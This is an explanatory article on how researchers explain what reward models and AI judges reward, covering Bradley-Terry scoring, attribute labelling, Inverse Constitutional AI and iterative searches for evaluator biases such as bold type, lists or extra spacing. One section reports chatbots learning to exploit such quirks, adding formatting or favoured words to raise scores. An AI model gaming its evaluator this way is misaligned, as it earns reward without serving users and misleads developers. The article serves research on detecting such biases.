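# Explaining what reward models and AI judges reward, using attributes labelled by language models

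## What reward models and AI judges are, and what an explanation of one says

Reward models and AI judges, which can both be called "learned evaluators", are models that score the output of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Developers rely on them because training a chatbot requires verdicts on far more answers than a team of annotators could read, and for many requests, such as a travel plan or a condolence letter, no test program can determine which of two answers is better. So developers collect a limited number of human verdicts, or write down some criteria, and have a model do the rest of the scoring.

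Learned evaluators do not reliably explain their scores. A reward model returns only a number. An AI judge usually writes a few sentences in support of its verdict, but they may not name what decided it. To explain the scores in plain words, researchers look for attributes, which are features that a response can have or lack and that can be stated in a phrase, such as "uses bullet lists" or "refuses the request". A language model labels which responses have which attributes, researchers use statistics on the labels to estimate how much each attribute counts, and they run further tests to check whether the evaluator responds to it. The resulting explanation is a sentence such as "on how-to questions, this reward model scores a list above the same content in prose".

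### From preference pairs to a score

A reward model learns from preference pairs, each made up of two responses to one prompt and a record of which one an annotator preferred. *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) describes how these pairs are usually collected. Annotators choose one of the two responses, sometimes marking on a scale how strongly they prefer it, and the developer labels the responses "chosen" and "rejected". Annotators often disagree, which caps the accuracy of reward models at somewhere between 60 and 70% on some older test sets.

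A reward model starts as a copy of an ordinary language model. A language model turns a text into a long list of numbers, and its final layer turns that list into a probability for each possible next word or piece of a word. Developers replace the final layer with a much smaller one that turns the list into a single number (Lochab and Zhang, 2025, *Energy-Based Reward Models for Robust Language Model Alignment*). This number, written r(x, y), is the score for response y to prompt x.

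To connect scores with choices, developers borrow a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons of any kind. The probability that response A beats response B is the logistic function, σ, of the difference between their scores:

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,A) - r(x,B))}}$$

If A scores 2.1 and B scores 0.9, the difference is 1.2. Since e to the power −1.2 is about 0.30, the predicted probability that an annotator would choose A is 1 divided by 1.30, or about 0.77. Equal scores give 50%, and a gap of 2.4 gives 92%. Training compares these predictions with annotators' actual choices. In this example, the penalty is −ln 0.77, or about 0.26, if the annotator chose A, and −ln 0.23, or about 1.46, if the annotator chose B. In the second case, training adjusts the two scores much more. *From Approximation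 to Emergence* (2026), a textbook treatment, describes this as logistic regression on reward differences.

The formula uses only the difference between the two scores. Adding 5 to both leaves the prediction at 77%, so training doesn't determine how high the scores for a given prompt should be overall. Advice about kettles and a poem can both score 2.1 without being equally good. Jiang, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations*, conclude that a score has no clear meaning outside a comparison. This is a problem for standard methods of explaining a model, which usually assume that its output can be interpreted. Sun and Shen (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, go further and argue that a reward model only has to put responses in the right order. Either way, an explanation should account for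 why one response to a prompt scored higher than another. When researchers write that a reward model "prefers" a response, they mean only that it scored higher than another response to the same prompt.

### Judges that write out a verdict

An AI judge is a language model that gives its verdict in text, so it needs no new output layer. A developer prompts it with the question, one or more responses and usually some criteria. It may pick the better of two responses, pick the best of four, or grade a single response. Some judges are ordinary chatbots given instructions. Others have had extra training for judging, and papers tend to call these generative reward models.

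*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes how that training commonly works. The judge writes a critique and then a verdict, and the training procedure checks only the verdict. Training can therefore reinforce a correct verdict even when the critique had little to do with it. This matters because readable reasons are a large part of the appeal of AI judges. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), an early study of the approach, listed explainability and scalability as its two key benefits. The study also found that, when comparing two answers side by side, most of the judges it tested favoured whichever came first. A reward model that scores each response separately cannot have this bias.

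### Where developers use them

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the chatbot in training writes responses, an evaluator scores them, and an algorithm makes the high-scoring kinds of response more likely, often with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. The evaluator was traditionally a reward model, but by 2026 practice was mixed. *GLM-5* (2026) combines fixed rules, reward models and judges, because reward models give steadier scores than judges but are easier to exploit. For tasks whose results are hard to verify, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) drops reward models altogether and has the model in training act as its own judge, guided by rubrics (lists of criteria). *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) uses one judge to compare each new response with a fixed reference response and another to grade research reports against a rubric.

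After a chatbot is trained, an evaluator can also choose among its responses. In best-of-N sampling, the chatbot writes several responses to one prompt, and the user sees only the one with the highest score. Developers also use scores to filter training data. On public leaderboards, an AI judge often replaces human readers. AlpacaEval, for example, ranks chatbots on 805 prompts by having GPT-4 compare each chatbot's answers with a reference model's.

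Researchers also test reward models and AI judges on the same benchmarks. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) mostly asks an evaluator to find the one correct response among four. In the paper's results, a small reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, scored highest with 84.1 out of 100, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted as a judge, scored 79.5. Such a benchmark measures how often an evaluator is right, but doesn't show what the evaluator was responding to when it chose correctly or incorrectly.

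### One score difference, many explanations

Suppose a reward model scores two responses to the prompt "How do I get limescale out of a kettle?" Response A is a bulleted list: fill the kettle halfway with equal parts of white vinegar and water; boil it and leave it for an hour; empty it and rinse it twice so that no taste remains. Response B is one sentence: "Boil some vinegar and water in it, let it stand a while and rinse it out." The model gives A a score of 2.1 and B a score of 0.9.

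A has bullets, is about twice as long, gives a ratio and a time, and adds a reason for the rinsing. Any one of these could account for the whole 1.2-point difference, and so could many combinations of them. The bullets might even have lowered A's score by 0.3 points while the detail raised it by 1.5. One score difference can't separate these effects, and a reader's hunch about which attribute matters is not evidence. More pairs will help only if the attributes vary separately in some of them, with some long answers in prose and some short ones in bullets.

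Some reward models give separate marks for correctness, verbosity and so on, and then combine them. This does not solve the puzzle because, as Jiang and colleagues point out, we still don't know what earned the mark for correctness. Formatting can also still affect the score. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) tested one of these models, ArmoRM, on pairs of responses that matched except for bold type, and it chose the bold version 98% of the time. When the responses differed only in the use of a list, it chose the version with the list 50.5% of the time.

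### What an explanation can claim

An explanation can be local, covering one verdict, or general, covering a tendency across many. Jiang and colleagues give a local example in which a reward model compared two answers to a request for advice on school exams. When they made the winning answer vaguer, its score fell but stayed above the loser's. When they made it encourage cheating, the other answer won. For this pair, harmlessness was decisive and helpfulness was not, at least for changes of that size. A general explanation draws on many verdicts and holds only for the kind of prompt behind them. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, examined the Skywork model that had led RewardBench 2. Over 512 prompts of many sorts, it preferred bold type and none of the other six formats they tried. Over 64 requests for how-to guides, it strongly preferred lists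 as well.

An attribute can go with high scores without causing them. In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) analysed votes from LMArena, a website whose visitors choose between two chatbots' answers. Responses with headings, lists and bold type had a predicted win rate 19 percentage points higher than responses of equal length without them. This is a correlation, and they acknowledge that such attributes may not be what moved the voters. For example, chatbots that format heavily may also give better-informed answers. The stronger, causal claim is that changing only the formatting would change the verdict. To support it, researchers have to intervene, typically by rewriting a response so that only the one attribute differs.

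A correlation can mislead us about why annotators prefer some responses to others. In another dataset that Movva and colleagues studied, responses that stressed environmental sustainability did 34 points worse. A reading of the examples suggested that this was because sustainability was irrelevant to the prompts, rather than because the annotators disliked environmentalism, and three quarters of the annotators placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. Correlations still deserve attention, because a reward model trained on those pairs can learn the pattern whatever its cause, and may then mark down responses that stress sustainability even when the question is about it.

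The annotators and the model need separate explanations, because their preferences can differ. Movva and colleagues explain human choices, while Wang and colleagues explain a trained model. In the data that Zhang and colleagues compared, both people and GPT-4 tended to prefer longer answers, lists and bold type, but only GPT-4 tended to prefer emojis and links. They also trained a reward model on pairs from which they had removed every response with bold type, and it still chose the bold version in 57.5% of 200 test pairs. That preference is slight, but it cannot have come from bold type in the preference data.

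Asking people what matters to them is also not enough to learn what they reward. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, used a dataset in which 1,396 participants first reported how much seven attributes mattered to them and then rated 29,347 responses from 21 language models. Length, formatting and the language of refusal, which the survey had not mentioned, tracked the ratings at least as closely as the researchers' text measures of the seven attributes did. Those measures are rough, so the comparison may somewhat understate how closely the ratings followed the seven attributes. Specific written comments were a better guide, since people who asked for shorter answers did give length less weight.

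### The steps, for a reward model that seems to like lists

Suppose a developer suspects that a reward model favours bullet lists. The developer first chooses prompts, since the preference may reverse between how-to questions and general chat, and collects responses with and without lists. The next step is to search for candidate attributes, including others that could explain the scores, such as length or level of detail. A language model, the labeller, then marks which response in each pair has more of each attribute, and a statistical model estimates the effect of a list when the other attributes are equal. The labeller makes mistakes (it may count numbered headings as a list), so the developer has to measure them. A second language model, the rewriter, turns lists into prose and prose into lists, and the developer checks whether the scores change. The evaluator's internal numbers, if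 they can be inspected, and a judge's written reasons, if it gave any, provide further evidence. The developer then tests the explanation on fresh responses and asks whether the preference is a shortcut, meaning an attribute that raises the score without making the response better for its purpose. The answer can vary with the purpose, since bullets may well improve a recipe but spoil a condolence letter. It makes sense to correct the preference data or the evaluator only after these checks.

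### What a chatbot learns from its evaluator

An evaluator's quirks are worth explaining because a chatbot in training learns whatever the evaluator rewards. Zhang and colleagues started with a reward model that chose the version with a list 51% of the time. After they added pairs in which the list always won, amounting to 0.7% of the data, the figure rose to 77.5%. Chatbots that they trained against reward models with such biases used more lists and bold type than before. The effect was strongest when the chatbot kept writing new responses for the reward model to score during training. Their explanation is that adding bullets is easier than improving an answer, so the chatbot learns to add bullets first.

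*Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) traces ChatGPT's frequent use of the word "goblin" to a reward signal. Mentions of the word rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1, and later models used it even more. Two thirds of the mentions came from an optional "Nerdy" personality that produced only 2.5% of all responses. OpenAI staff compared how each reward signal had scored outputs with and without "goblin" or "gremlin" for the same task. The signal meant to encourage the Nerdy style gave higher scores to outputs with these words in 76.2% of the datasets they audited. The habit had also spread to responses outside that personality, where the signal was never applied. OpenAI removed the signal and filtered the training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and it also mentioned goblins often.

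## Choosing the question and collecting responses to compare

OpenAI could trace the goblins because it had outputs for the same task with and without the word. Every method of explaining an evaluator depends on such comparisons, and the choice of prompts and responses limits what can be found statistically. A developer has to decide what to explain before collecting anything.

### Three questions that need different data

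One possible question is which attributes people favour when they choose between responses. Answering it requires a dataset of response pairs that people have already judged, but no reward model. The answer shows what a reward model trained on those pairs could learn.

A developer who asks instead what a particular evaluator rewards doesn't need human verdicts. The developer can write new prompts, sample as many responses as the budget allows and have the evaluator score them, but these responses may be unlike the ones the evaluator scores in actual use.

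The third question is what one evaluator rewards that a second one does not. Both have to judge the same pairs, because otherwise a difference in the results might come from the pairs. Wang and colleagues use this comparison to define a bias as an attribute that raises the reward model's score on average when added, while an AI judge picks the version with the attribute less than half the time. Their judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, stands in for human readers. This saves money, but the search misses any attribute that both models wrongly favour, and a mistake by the judge can make a sound preference look like a bias. One of their 17 final candidates, which not everyone would call a flaw, was advising users who ask about conspiracy theories to see a mental health professional if the topic distresses them.

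The answers to the first and third questions can seem to conflict. In *DSArena* (2026), people and AI judges compared 500 pairs of data-analysis results produced by AI agents. People chose the result with more generated files 64.9% of the time, so they appear to like extra files. The judges chose it 71.7% of the time on average, so a developer who replaced the people with judges would reward extra files too much.

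Two evaluators can also disagree about which response is better while agreeing about the responses' attributes. In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 21 AI judges compare 50,013 pairs of responses, both overall and on 87 attributes. They excluded two judges whose choices depended strongly on the order of the responses. The other 19 split 8 to 11 over which of two home workouts was better, yet all 19 rated the second more specific, and all 18 that gave a consistent answer rated the first more insightful. Across the collection, when two judges picked different winners, they still agreed 85.9% of the time about which response had more of an attribute, though only 64.2% of the time for factual accuracy. Much of the disagreement therefore seems to come from how heavily each judge weighs an attribute, which is what an explanation has to estimate.

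### Measurable and expressed preferences

Movva and colleagues divide the making of a preference dataset into three steps. Someone picks a prompt x, one or more writers or models produce responses A and B, and an annotator gives a verdict y. The probability of any particular example is the product of three terms:

$$P(x, A, B, y) = P(x)\cdot P(A, B \mid x)\cdot P(y \mid x, A, B)$$

The first two terms determine the dataset's *measurable preferences*, which are the attributes that differ between the two responses in a pair. The third determines its *expressed preferences*, which are the attributes that predict which response wins. A preference can be expressed only if it is measurable. If both responses in every pair are religious in outlook, or both are secular, we can't tell from the verdicts which outlook the annotators prefer.

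The attribute being studied has to differ between responses to the same prompt. Suppose a developer collects two answers to each of 1,000 prompts, and half of the 2,000 answers contain a list. If both answers to every how-to prompt are lists and both answers to every other prompt are prose, no pair compares a list with prose. A reward model's scores are meaningful only as differences between responses to the same prompt, so these 1,000 pairs can't show whether it favours lists.

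When an attribute is missing from a set of results, it may have no effect on the evaluator's verdicts, or the paired responses may never have differed in it. The developer can find out which by listing the measurable preferences, meaning the attributes on which the pairs do differ. This requires no verdicts, so the developer can do it before paying any annotators. Movva and colleagues make this list with a sparse autoencoder, a small network that here picks out the recurring differences between paired responses.

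### How sampling decides what can differ

Two datasets show how much the method of producing responses matters. Annotators for PRISM and Community Alignment were both told to start conversations about values. PRISM's responses came independently from 21 language models at a high temperature, which makes the choice of each next word more random. Community Alignment's came mainly from one model, prompted to write several responses with diverse values.

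Movva and colleagues found that the measurable preferences in PRISM were mostly about tone, style and whether the model engaged at all. On abortion or religion, for instance, one response gave substantive information and the other declined to answer. In Community Alignment, the responses were fairly similar in style but differed in content, for example luxury or budget travel, practical steps or advice about mindset, and optimism or social criticism. Movva and colleagues think the sampling method probably caused this difference, but the annotators and their prompts also differed, so the comparison alone can't prove it.

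A more controlled experiment in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025), the paper that introduced Community Alignment, supports them. It tested 21 models on 60 everyday prompts, looking for responses that leaned towards traditional values, such as religion, or towards "survival" values, meaning economic and physical security. Among sets of four responses sampled independently from one model, 15% included at least one that leaned traditional, and 30% included at least one that leaned towards survival. Asking a model instead to "generate four responses that represent diverse values" raised these figures to 60% and 53%. The models could write such responses but rarely did by default. Raising the temperature did not reliably help, since different words can express the same values.

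They then built three versions of the PRISM data with the same prompts. The first used independent samples from a single Llama model, the second used PRISM's original responses from 21 models, and the third used sets of four diverse responses that they asked the Llama model to write together. An AI judge marked which response was closer to a chosen value, such as tradition, and they fine-tuned models on its verdicts. Models trained on either of the first two versions beat their starting model on that value only about half the time, no better than chance. Models trained on the third version beat it roughly 70 to 90% of the time. The same judge compared the responses in all three versions, so the difference came from the responses.

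Asking for variation can also produce responses that few chatbots would give unprompted. In Community Alignment, a beginner asked for help building a website, and one response began with the environmental impact of web hosting. Requests for variation probably explain why so many answers in the dataset lost for raising sustainability where it was irrelevant. A developer who requests an attribute should check that it suits the prompts, or the results will mostly reflect a dislike of irrelevant content.

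### Broad and narrow prompts

The prompts matter as much as the responses. The Skywork reward model that Wang and colleagues examined favoured lists on how-to requests but not on a broad mixture of prompts, so a developer who tested only the broad mixture would have concluded that it did not favour lists.

An average over mixed prompts can hide a preference that applies to only one kind of prompt. If a list adds 2 points to the score on how-to questions and nothing elsewhere, and one prompt in twenty is a how-to question, the average gain is 0.1 points, which is easy to miss among the other differences between responses. If lists also lowered the score on requests for condolence letters, the two effects could cancel out. Wang and colleagues therefore search one topic at a time. On questions about politics, they found that the model gave higher scores to responses with three spaces between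 words. When they tried the same change on their other topics, it raised the score on most, but not all, of the conversational ones.

Differences between people and AI judges also depend on the prompts. In *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026), people and judges agreed about 70% of the time on a combined preference dataset but only about 30% of the time on legal advice. Random choices would agree about 50% of the time, so the judges must have systematically chosen the legal answers that people rejected. *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025) tested 47 attributes and found that annotators rewarded creative and engaging responses more than judges did. For technical queries, the differences between people and judges were not statistically significant.

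Sometimes the evaluator should change its preference with the prompt. The benchmark *RMGAP* (2026) starts with four responses in different styles and has a language model write a new prompt to suit each one, without naming the style. A brief response might suit someone reading on a phone between meetings, while a detailed one might suit someone preparing a lesson. A good evaluator should pick a different response for each prompt. An evaluator that always picks the same style could still appear to have good judgment if it were tested only on the prompt that suits that style.

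### Preferences that reverse between datasets

Movva and colleagues tested whether people's preferences hold across five datasets. They took 10,000 random pairs of responses from each dataset and had GPT-5 mini, a language model, mark which response in each pair showed more of each of 12 attributes. They then estimated how each attribute changed a response's predicted win rate against another response of equal length. Several attributes raised the predicted win rate in one dataset and lowered it in another. The table below shows results for four of the datasets. Its figures on refusals come from their separate analysis of each dataset.

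| Dataset | What people chose between | Jokes and informal tone | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | Comments by other users, ranked by upvotes | Favoured | No attribute about refusing found |
| LMArena | Two chatbots' answers to a visitor's prompt | Favoured | Refusing a request: −31 points |
| HH-RLHF | Answers from chatbots under training at Anthropic | Disfavoured | Helping with a violent or illegal request: −14 points |
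| PRISM | Answers from 21 models, often on contested topics | Disfavoured | Declining to give an opinion on a controversial topic: −14 points |

The preference on refusals reverses most sharply between LMArena and HH-RLHF. In the LMArena pairs where the attribute was strongest, one model had refused a toxic request and the other had complied, and voters overwhelmingly chose the one that complied. HH-RLHF's annotators tended to choose the refusal. PRISM differs from both because it involves declining to discuss abortion rather than declining to help with violence, though a careless label could put both under "refuses". On Reddit, where people write the responses, there was no measurable preference about refusing.

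Humour may be preferred more often in the Reddit data than in PRISM because the datasets differ in their prompts and responses as well as in their people. Reddit's jokes come from human commenters and may be funnier, and a joke about abortion is riskier than one about a household repair. The source of the verdicts also matters. Cao and colleagues found that the preferred responses tended to be wordier in Nectar, where an AI supplied the verdicts, and less wordy in PPE Best-of-K, where the verdicts follow a benchmark's criteria. To learn whether two groups of people differ in taste, a researcher would have to show both groups the same pairs.

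Across the datasets, people tended to favour direct, relevant answers and structured formatting. Other preferences varied, so a developer who pools several datasets may get an average that describes none of them. If jokes add 8 points in one dataset and subtract 8 in another of the same size, the pooled estimate will be close to zero. It is safer to estimate the effects in each dataset separately and combine them only where they agree.

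### Prompts, models, numbers and held-out data

Real prompts show what users ask, but they are hard to sort. Wang and colleagues tried public chat logs and struggled to extract coherent, non-toxic groups of prompts on a wide range of topics. Instead, they wrote 20 topic descriptions, had one language model invent situations under each, and had another write several prompts for each situation. These synthetic prompts suit a narrow question such as the one about lists, though Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they may not match what real users ask. A sensible compromise is to search with synthetic prompts and then check whether the important findings hold on real ones.

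It helps to separate prompts that have a single correct answer from the rest. Movva and colleagues removed most mathematics and coding questions because correctness might largely determine the verdicts on them, and their method would be unlikely to detect correctness. Their findings therefore apply to the more subjective prompts that remained.

The responses should include some from the chatbot that the evaluator will score, because the evaluator's quirks will affect that chatbot. The responses should also be varied. Wang and colleagues, for example, sampled from six open models with between 1 billion and 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), at a temperature of 1. But if the largest model writes both the best answers and the most lists, lists will seem to raise scores when the better content is responsible. *One Bias After Another* (2026) raises the related concern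 that reward models may favour the style of whichever models wrote their training data. Including pairs in which both responses come from the same model reduces both problems.

The number of pairs needed depends on what fraction of them differ in the attribute. For a simple win rate near 50%, the 95% margin of error is about 1/√n, where n is the number of pairs that differ. The margin is 10 percentage points with 100 such pairs and 5 with 400. If one pair in ten differs in its use of lists, the developer needs about 4,000 pairs in total to reach the 5-point margin, and more if lists usually come with other attributes. In *DSArena*, people and judges differed by 2.9 points in how often they chose the wordier result, a gap too small to distinguish reliably from chance with 500 comparisons.

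Predicting verdicts takes fewer examples than measuring each attribute's effect. When Cao and colleagues fitted attribute weights to the verdicts in three datasets, accuracy improved little after 128 to 256 labelled pairs. The individual weights may still have been imprecise, because different sets of weights can predict the same winners. For a rare attribute, creating pairs that differ in it, by prompting or rewriting, is usually more efficient than sampling until enough turn up.

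Finally, the developer should set some data aside before looking for patterns. Wang and colleagues proposed attributes on one set of prompts, filtered them on a second and tested the remaining 17 on a third. Only 10 of the 17 passed for both the reward model and the judge, although the last test also used a stricter threshold. All responses to one prompt should be on the same side of the split, or the test will partly reuse prompts from the search. Cao and colleagues held out a quarter of the pairs from each of their 17 sources, which tests an explanation on new pairs from the same sources. To claim that it holds more widely, a developer should hold out an entire topic or dataset.

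## Finding candidate attributes

Once a developer has pairs of responses and an evaluator's verdicts on them, they list the attributes that might explain those verdicts. The list may include attributes that turn out not to matter, since later tests will remove them. A missing attribute is harder to fix, because those tests cover only what is on the list. A developer can write the list by hand, have a language model propose it from examples, or train a small network to find recurring differences between responses and then name them.

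### Writing the list in advance

The quickest method is to list the attributes people usually suspect, such as length, bullets, flattery and a confident tone, and then decide how to detect each one. A short program can count words or find bullets, but a language model has to judge whether a tone is confident. Some lists contain only attributes that a program can detect. *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (2026) examines how a language model chooses between items such as names or numbers, and records attributes such as an item's length, whether it starts with a vowel and whether it came first in the prompt.

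A fixed list lets researchers compare evaluators on the same attributes. *Learning What Evaluators Value* (2026) compares human, GPT and Llama reviewers of papers from ICLR, a machine-learning conference, on three criteria: soundness, contribution and presentation. GPT's weighting of the criteria was closer to the human reviewers' than Llama's was. GPT was also more consistent, with a noise level nearly a quarter of the human reviewers'. Researchers can also use a fixed list to compare subjects. *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings* (2025) applies one set of 21 categories, including conciseness and humour, to choices about topics as different as computer science and the arts.

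A fixed list can't reveal anything its writer didn't think of. If some reviewers also cared about a paper's originality, and originality affected none of the three criteria, its influence would look like noise. Few people would have thought to include mentions of goblins or three spaces between words. Movva and colleagues expect such surprises to become more common as researchers collect preferences in new and more specialised fields.

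Leaving an attribute off the list can also distort the results for the attributes on it. In the kettle example, response A had both bullets and more detail. If the list includes bullets but not detail, and the two usually occur together, the analysis will count points given for detail as points for bullets. A fixed list therefore works best when earlier research has found the main attributes. For a new evaluator or an unfamiliar kind of prompt, the developer needs a method that can find candidate attributes in the data.

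### Inverse Constitutional AI

Language models can read far more pairs than a person can, and they can say in words how two responses differ. The best-known method that relies on this takes its name from Constitutional AI, a way of training chatbots in which a language model judges responses by a written list of principles, or "constitution". Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, run the process backwards. They start with verdicts and look for a short list of principles that would lead a language model to the same verdicts. In symbols, they look for the constitution c that solves

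$$\max_{c}\ \text{agreement}\big(p_o,\ p_M(c)\big)\quad\text{subject to } |c|\le n$$

where p_o stands for the original verdicts, p_M(c) for the verdicts that language model M gives when it follows c, and n for the largest number of principles allowed, usually five. Agreement is the percentage of pairs on which the two sets of verdicts match. Trying every possible list is out of the question, so they approximate the best one in five steps:

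1. **Generate.** A language model reads one pair, with a note of which response won, and proposes several rules of ten words or fewer that might explain the choice. Each begins "Select the response that...". The model does this separately for every pair.
2. **Cluster.** An embedding model turns each rule into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, called an embedding. A standard algorithm, k-means, then groups rules with similar embeddings, so that "is more polite" and "uses a politer tone" should end up together.
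3. **Keep one per cluster.** The program picks one rule at random from each group and drops the rest as near-duplicates.
4. **Test.** A language model applies each remaining rule to every pair and answers "A", "B" or "None", the last meaning that the rule doesn't apply. The program counts how often the answer matches the real verdict.
5. **Filter.** The program drops rules that don't help to predict the verdicts and rules that apply to fewer than 10% of pairs. It ranks the others by the number of right answers minus the number of wrong ones and keeps the top n.

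The ranking in the last step balances how often a rule applies against how often it is right. Findeis and colleagues report that a rule to choose the response with a numbered list applied to 12.2% of the 648 pairs in the AlpacaEval data and was right 73.4% of the time. That is about 58 right answers and 21 wrong ones, a net gain of 37. A rule to choose the "overly lengthy" response applied to 80.4% of pairs but was right only 52.2% of the time, a net gain of about 23. The numbered-list rule would therefore rank higher, even though it doesn't apply to most pairs.

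Findeis and colleagues removed parts of the procedure in turn and found that testing and filtering mattered most. On one small dataset that they had built on arbitrary rules, such as preferring cats to dogs, a model that followed the principles from the full procedure matched 87% of the verdicts. When they instead picked principles at random after clustering, it matched 52%, about as good as guessing. A language model can find a plausible reason for almost any choice, so a proposed attribute is weak evidence until someone has tested it on other pairs.

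The wording of the prompt also affects which attributes the model proposes. Given a winning response, it tends to propose merits, but the developer also needs to know which faults the evaluator rewards. Findeis and colleagues therefore use two prompts, one of which tells the model that the annotator was selecting bad responses. When they used a single neutral prompt instead, agreement fell from 84% to 63% on a dataset in which the worse response always won.

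### What a list of principles leaves out

Agreement with the original verdicts is an imperfect measure of a constitution. On the AlpacaEval data, GPT-4o matched 73% of human verdicts when asked only for the better response, and 68% when it followed a constitution. Its own preferences were already close to the annotators', so there was little room for a constitution to improve agreement. The benefit was much clearer after the researchers reversed every verdict, when GPT-4o's agreement was 27% without a constitution and 66% with one. All these figures come from pairs that were not used to write the principles.

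Different lists can also explain the same data about equally well. In three of six runs on the original AlpacaEval verdicts, the final list included a principle in favour of wordy or redundant responses. Another run produced a list about neutral tone, correct spelling and consistent formatting. Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, found that different language models also proposed lists with different meanings from the same data, though the lists predicted verdicts with similar accuracy. A developer who runs the procedure once should treat the result as one possible list of candidates. An attribute that returns in several runs, or with several models, is a stronger candidate.

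Clifford and colleagues also found that many of the proposed principles were too narrow to apply to more than a few pairs, while the broader ones were often vague. A principle such as "select the clearer response" leaves most of the decision to the model that applies it. Their modified procedure, ICAI+, tests each principle on a small sample as soon as the language model proposes it. In most runs, ICAI+ dropped principles that were right less than 55% of the time. If a principle scored between 55% and 65%, ICAI+ gave the language model examples of where the principle had worked and failed, and the model rewrote it. The new principles applied to more pairs and overlapped less. Yet across three datasets and six models, a language model that followed them correctly predicted 65.5% of held-out verdicts, compared with 64.5% for the original procedure, a difference well within the margin of error.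 Better wording makes principles easier to read and test, but doesn't necessarily make the list more predictive.

The 10% threshold in the filtering step can exclude attributes that are rare but important. In HH-RLHF, only 9% of pairs differed in whether a response helped with a violent or illegal request, so a principle about this could fall below the threshold. Findeis and colleagues warn that the data may have a harmful bias even if no harmful principle appears in the results. To find biases, they tested 400 candidates on 1,000 pairs, read through the results themselves, and then tested the suspicious candidates on more than 13,000 pairs.

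### Searching in rounds

Inverse Constitutional AI works on a finished set of verdicts and proposes its principles in one round. A developer who can query the evaluator can instead propose attributes, measure their effects with new text, and use the results to propose better ones. Wang and colleagues built such a search for reward models. It looks for attributes that raise the reward model's score but make a reference judge less likely to prefer the text, so it has to measure both effects.

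Both measures rely on counterfactual pairs. For prompt x, a rewriter produces two versions of a response, y₁ with attribute A and y₀ without it. The first measure, R(A), is the average amount by which the attribute raises the reward model's score r:

$$R(A) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_0)\,\big]$$

The second, J(A), is the attribute's win rate with the judge:

$$J(A) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,j(x, y_1, y_0)\,\big]$$

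Here j is 1 if the judge prefers the version with the attribute, 0.5 if it calls a tie and 0 if it prefers the version without. 𝔼 is the average over prompts and over the pairs for each prompt. Suppose adding an attribute to four responses changes their scores by +1.2, +0.6, −0.4 and +0.2. R(A) is 1.6 divided by 4, or 0.4. If the judge prefers the version with the attribute once, calls one tie and prefers the version without it twice, J(A) is 1.5 divided by 4, or 0.375. Since R(A) is above 0 and J(A) is below 0.5, the attribute counts as a candidate bias.

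The search runs separately for each topic:

1. **Propose.** Six language models write responses to the prompts, and the reward model scores them. Another language model sees several responses to one prompt, sorted by score, and suggests attributes that are more common at one end. After it has done this for many prompts, a language model groups similar suggestions and keeps 64.
2. **Measure.** The program estimates R(A) for each candidate on a small batch of prompts and drops some of those with negative values. It then estimates J(A) for the rest and drops some of those that the judge favours. Measuring R(A) first saves calls to the judge, which were the main expense.
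3. **Select.** The program keeps the 16 candidates nearest the best trade-off between the two measures. A candidate is on this "Pareto frontier" if no other candidate beats it on one measure without doing worse on the other.
4. **Vary.** A language model sees each survivor with its history of results and writes four variations. These join the survivors for the next round of measurement.

After five rounds of measurement, 10 candidates remain for each topic. Wang and colleagues test these on new prompts with three different rewriters and discard any whose effects could be due to chance. This usually leaves between zero and five candidates per topic.

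Like Findeis and colleagues, they mislead the proposer to make it look for faults. They reverse the scores, so the responses the reward model scored highest appear to be the worst. They also don't tell the proposer that the aim is to find biases in a reward model, because it might then just repeat well-known biases from its training data.

One chain of variations shows why repeating the steps can help. It led to the preference for three spaces between words on questions about politics, although none of the sampled responses had such spacing:

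| Round of variation | Attribute | R(A) | J(A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Minor spelling or typing errors | −0.40 | 0.06 |
| 1 | Repeated or doubled words | −0.76 | 0.00 |
| 2 | Extra spacing between words | +0.91 | 0.22 |
| 3 | Three spaces between words | +0.41 | 0.03 |

The chain began with a single typing error in one response. The reward model lowered its score for spelling errors and doubled words, so neither was a bias, and a search that kept only attributes with a positive R(A) would have stopped there. The search probably kept these two because the judge penalized them strongly enough to put them near the frontier. Two steps later, the search had moved from typing errors to spacing, and the reward model's score went up.

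### How far the search can reach

To check whether several rounds help, Wang and colleagues compared three versions of the search, each testing 320 candidates per topic. One used five rounds with four variations of each survivor, another used three rounds with eight variations, and the last tested all 320 at once. They scored each version by adding up R(A) for the attributes that passed every test, with less credit for an attribute that resembled a stronger one. The five-round search did best and the single round did worst. But they ran each version only once, and found attributes that passed for only six of the 20 topics. The ranking is plausible, given chains like the one above, but another set of runs could change it.

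They also tested whether the proposer would notice a planted preference. They changed a reward model's scores according to whether a response had headings, had a list or opened with a word such as "Sure", and added random noise. The proposer could still suggest the opening word when the noise was much larger than the planted effect. This suggests that it partly lists whatever differs between the responses, rather than relying only on the scores. Its success depended heavily on how common the attribute was, and was highest when a good share of responses had the attribute and a good share didn't, although the estimates are rough because each condition had only ten trials. An attribute missing from all the samples can enter the search only through later variations.

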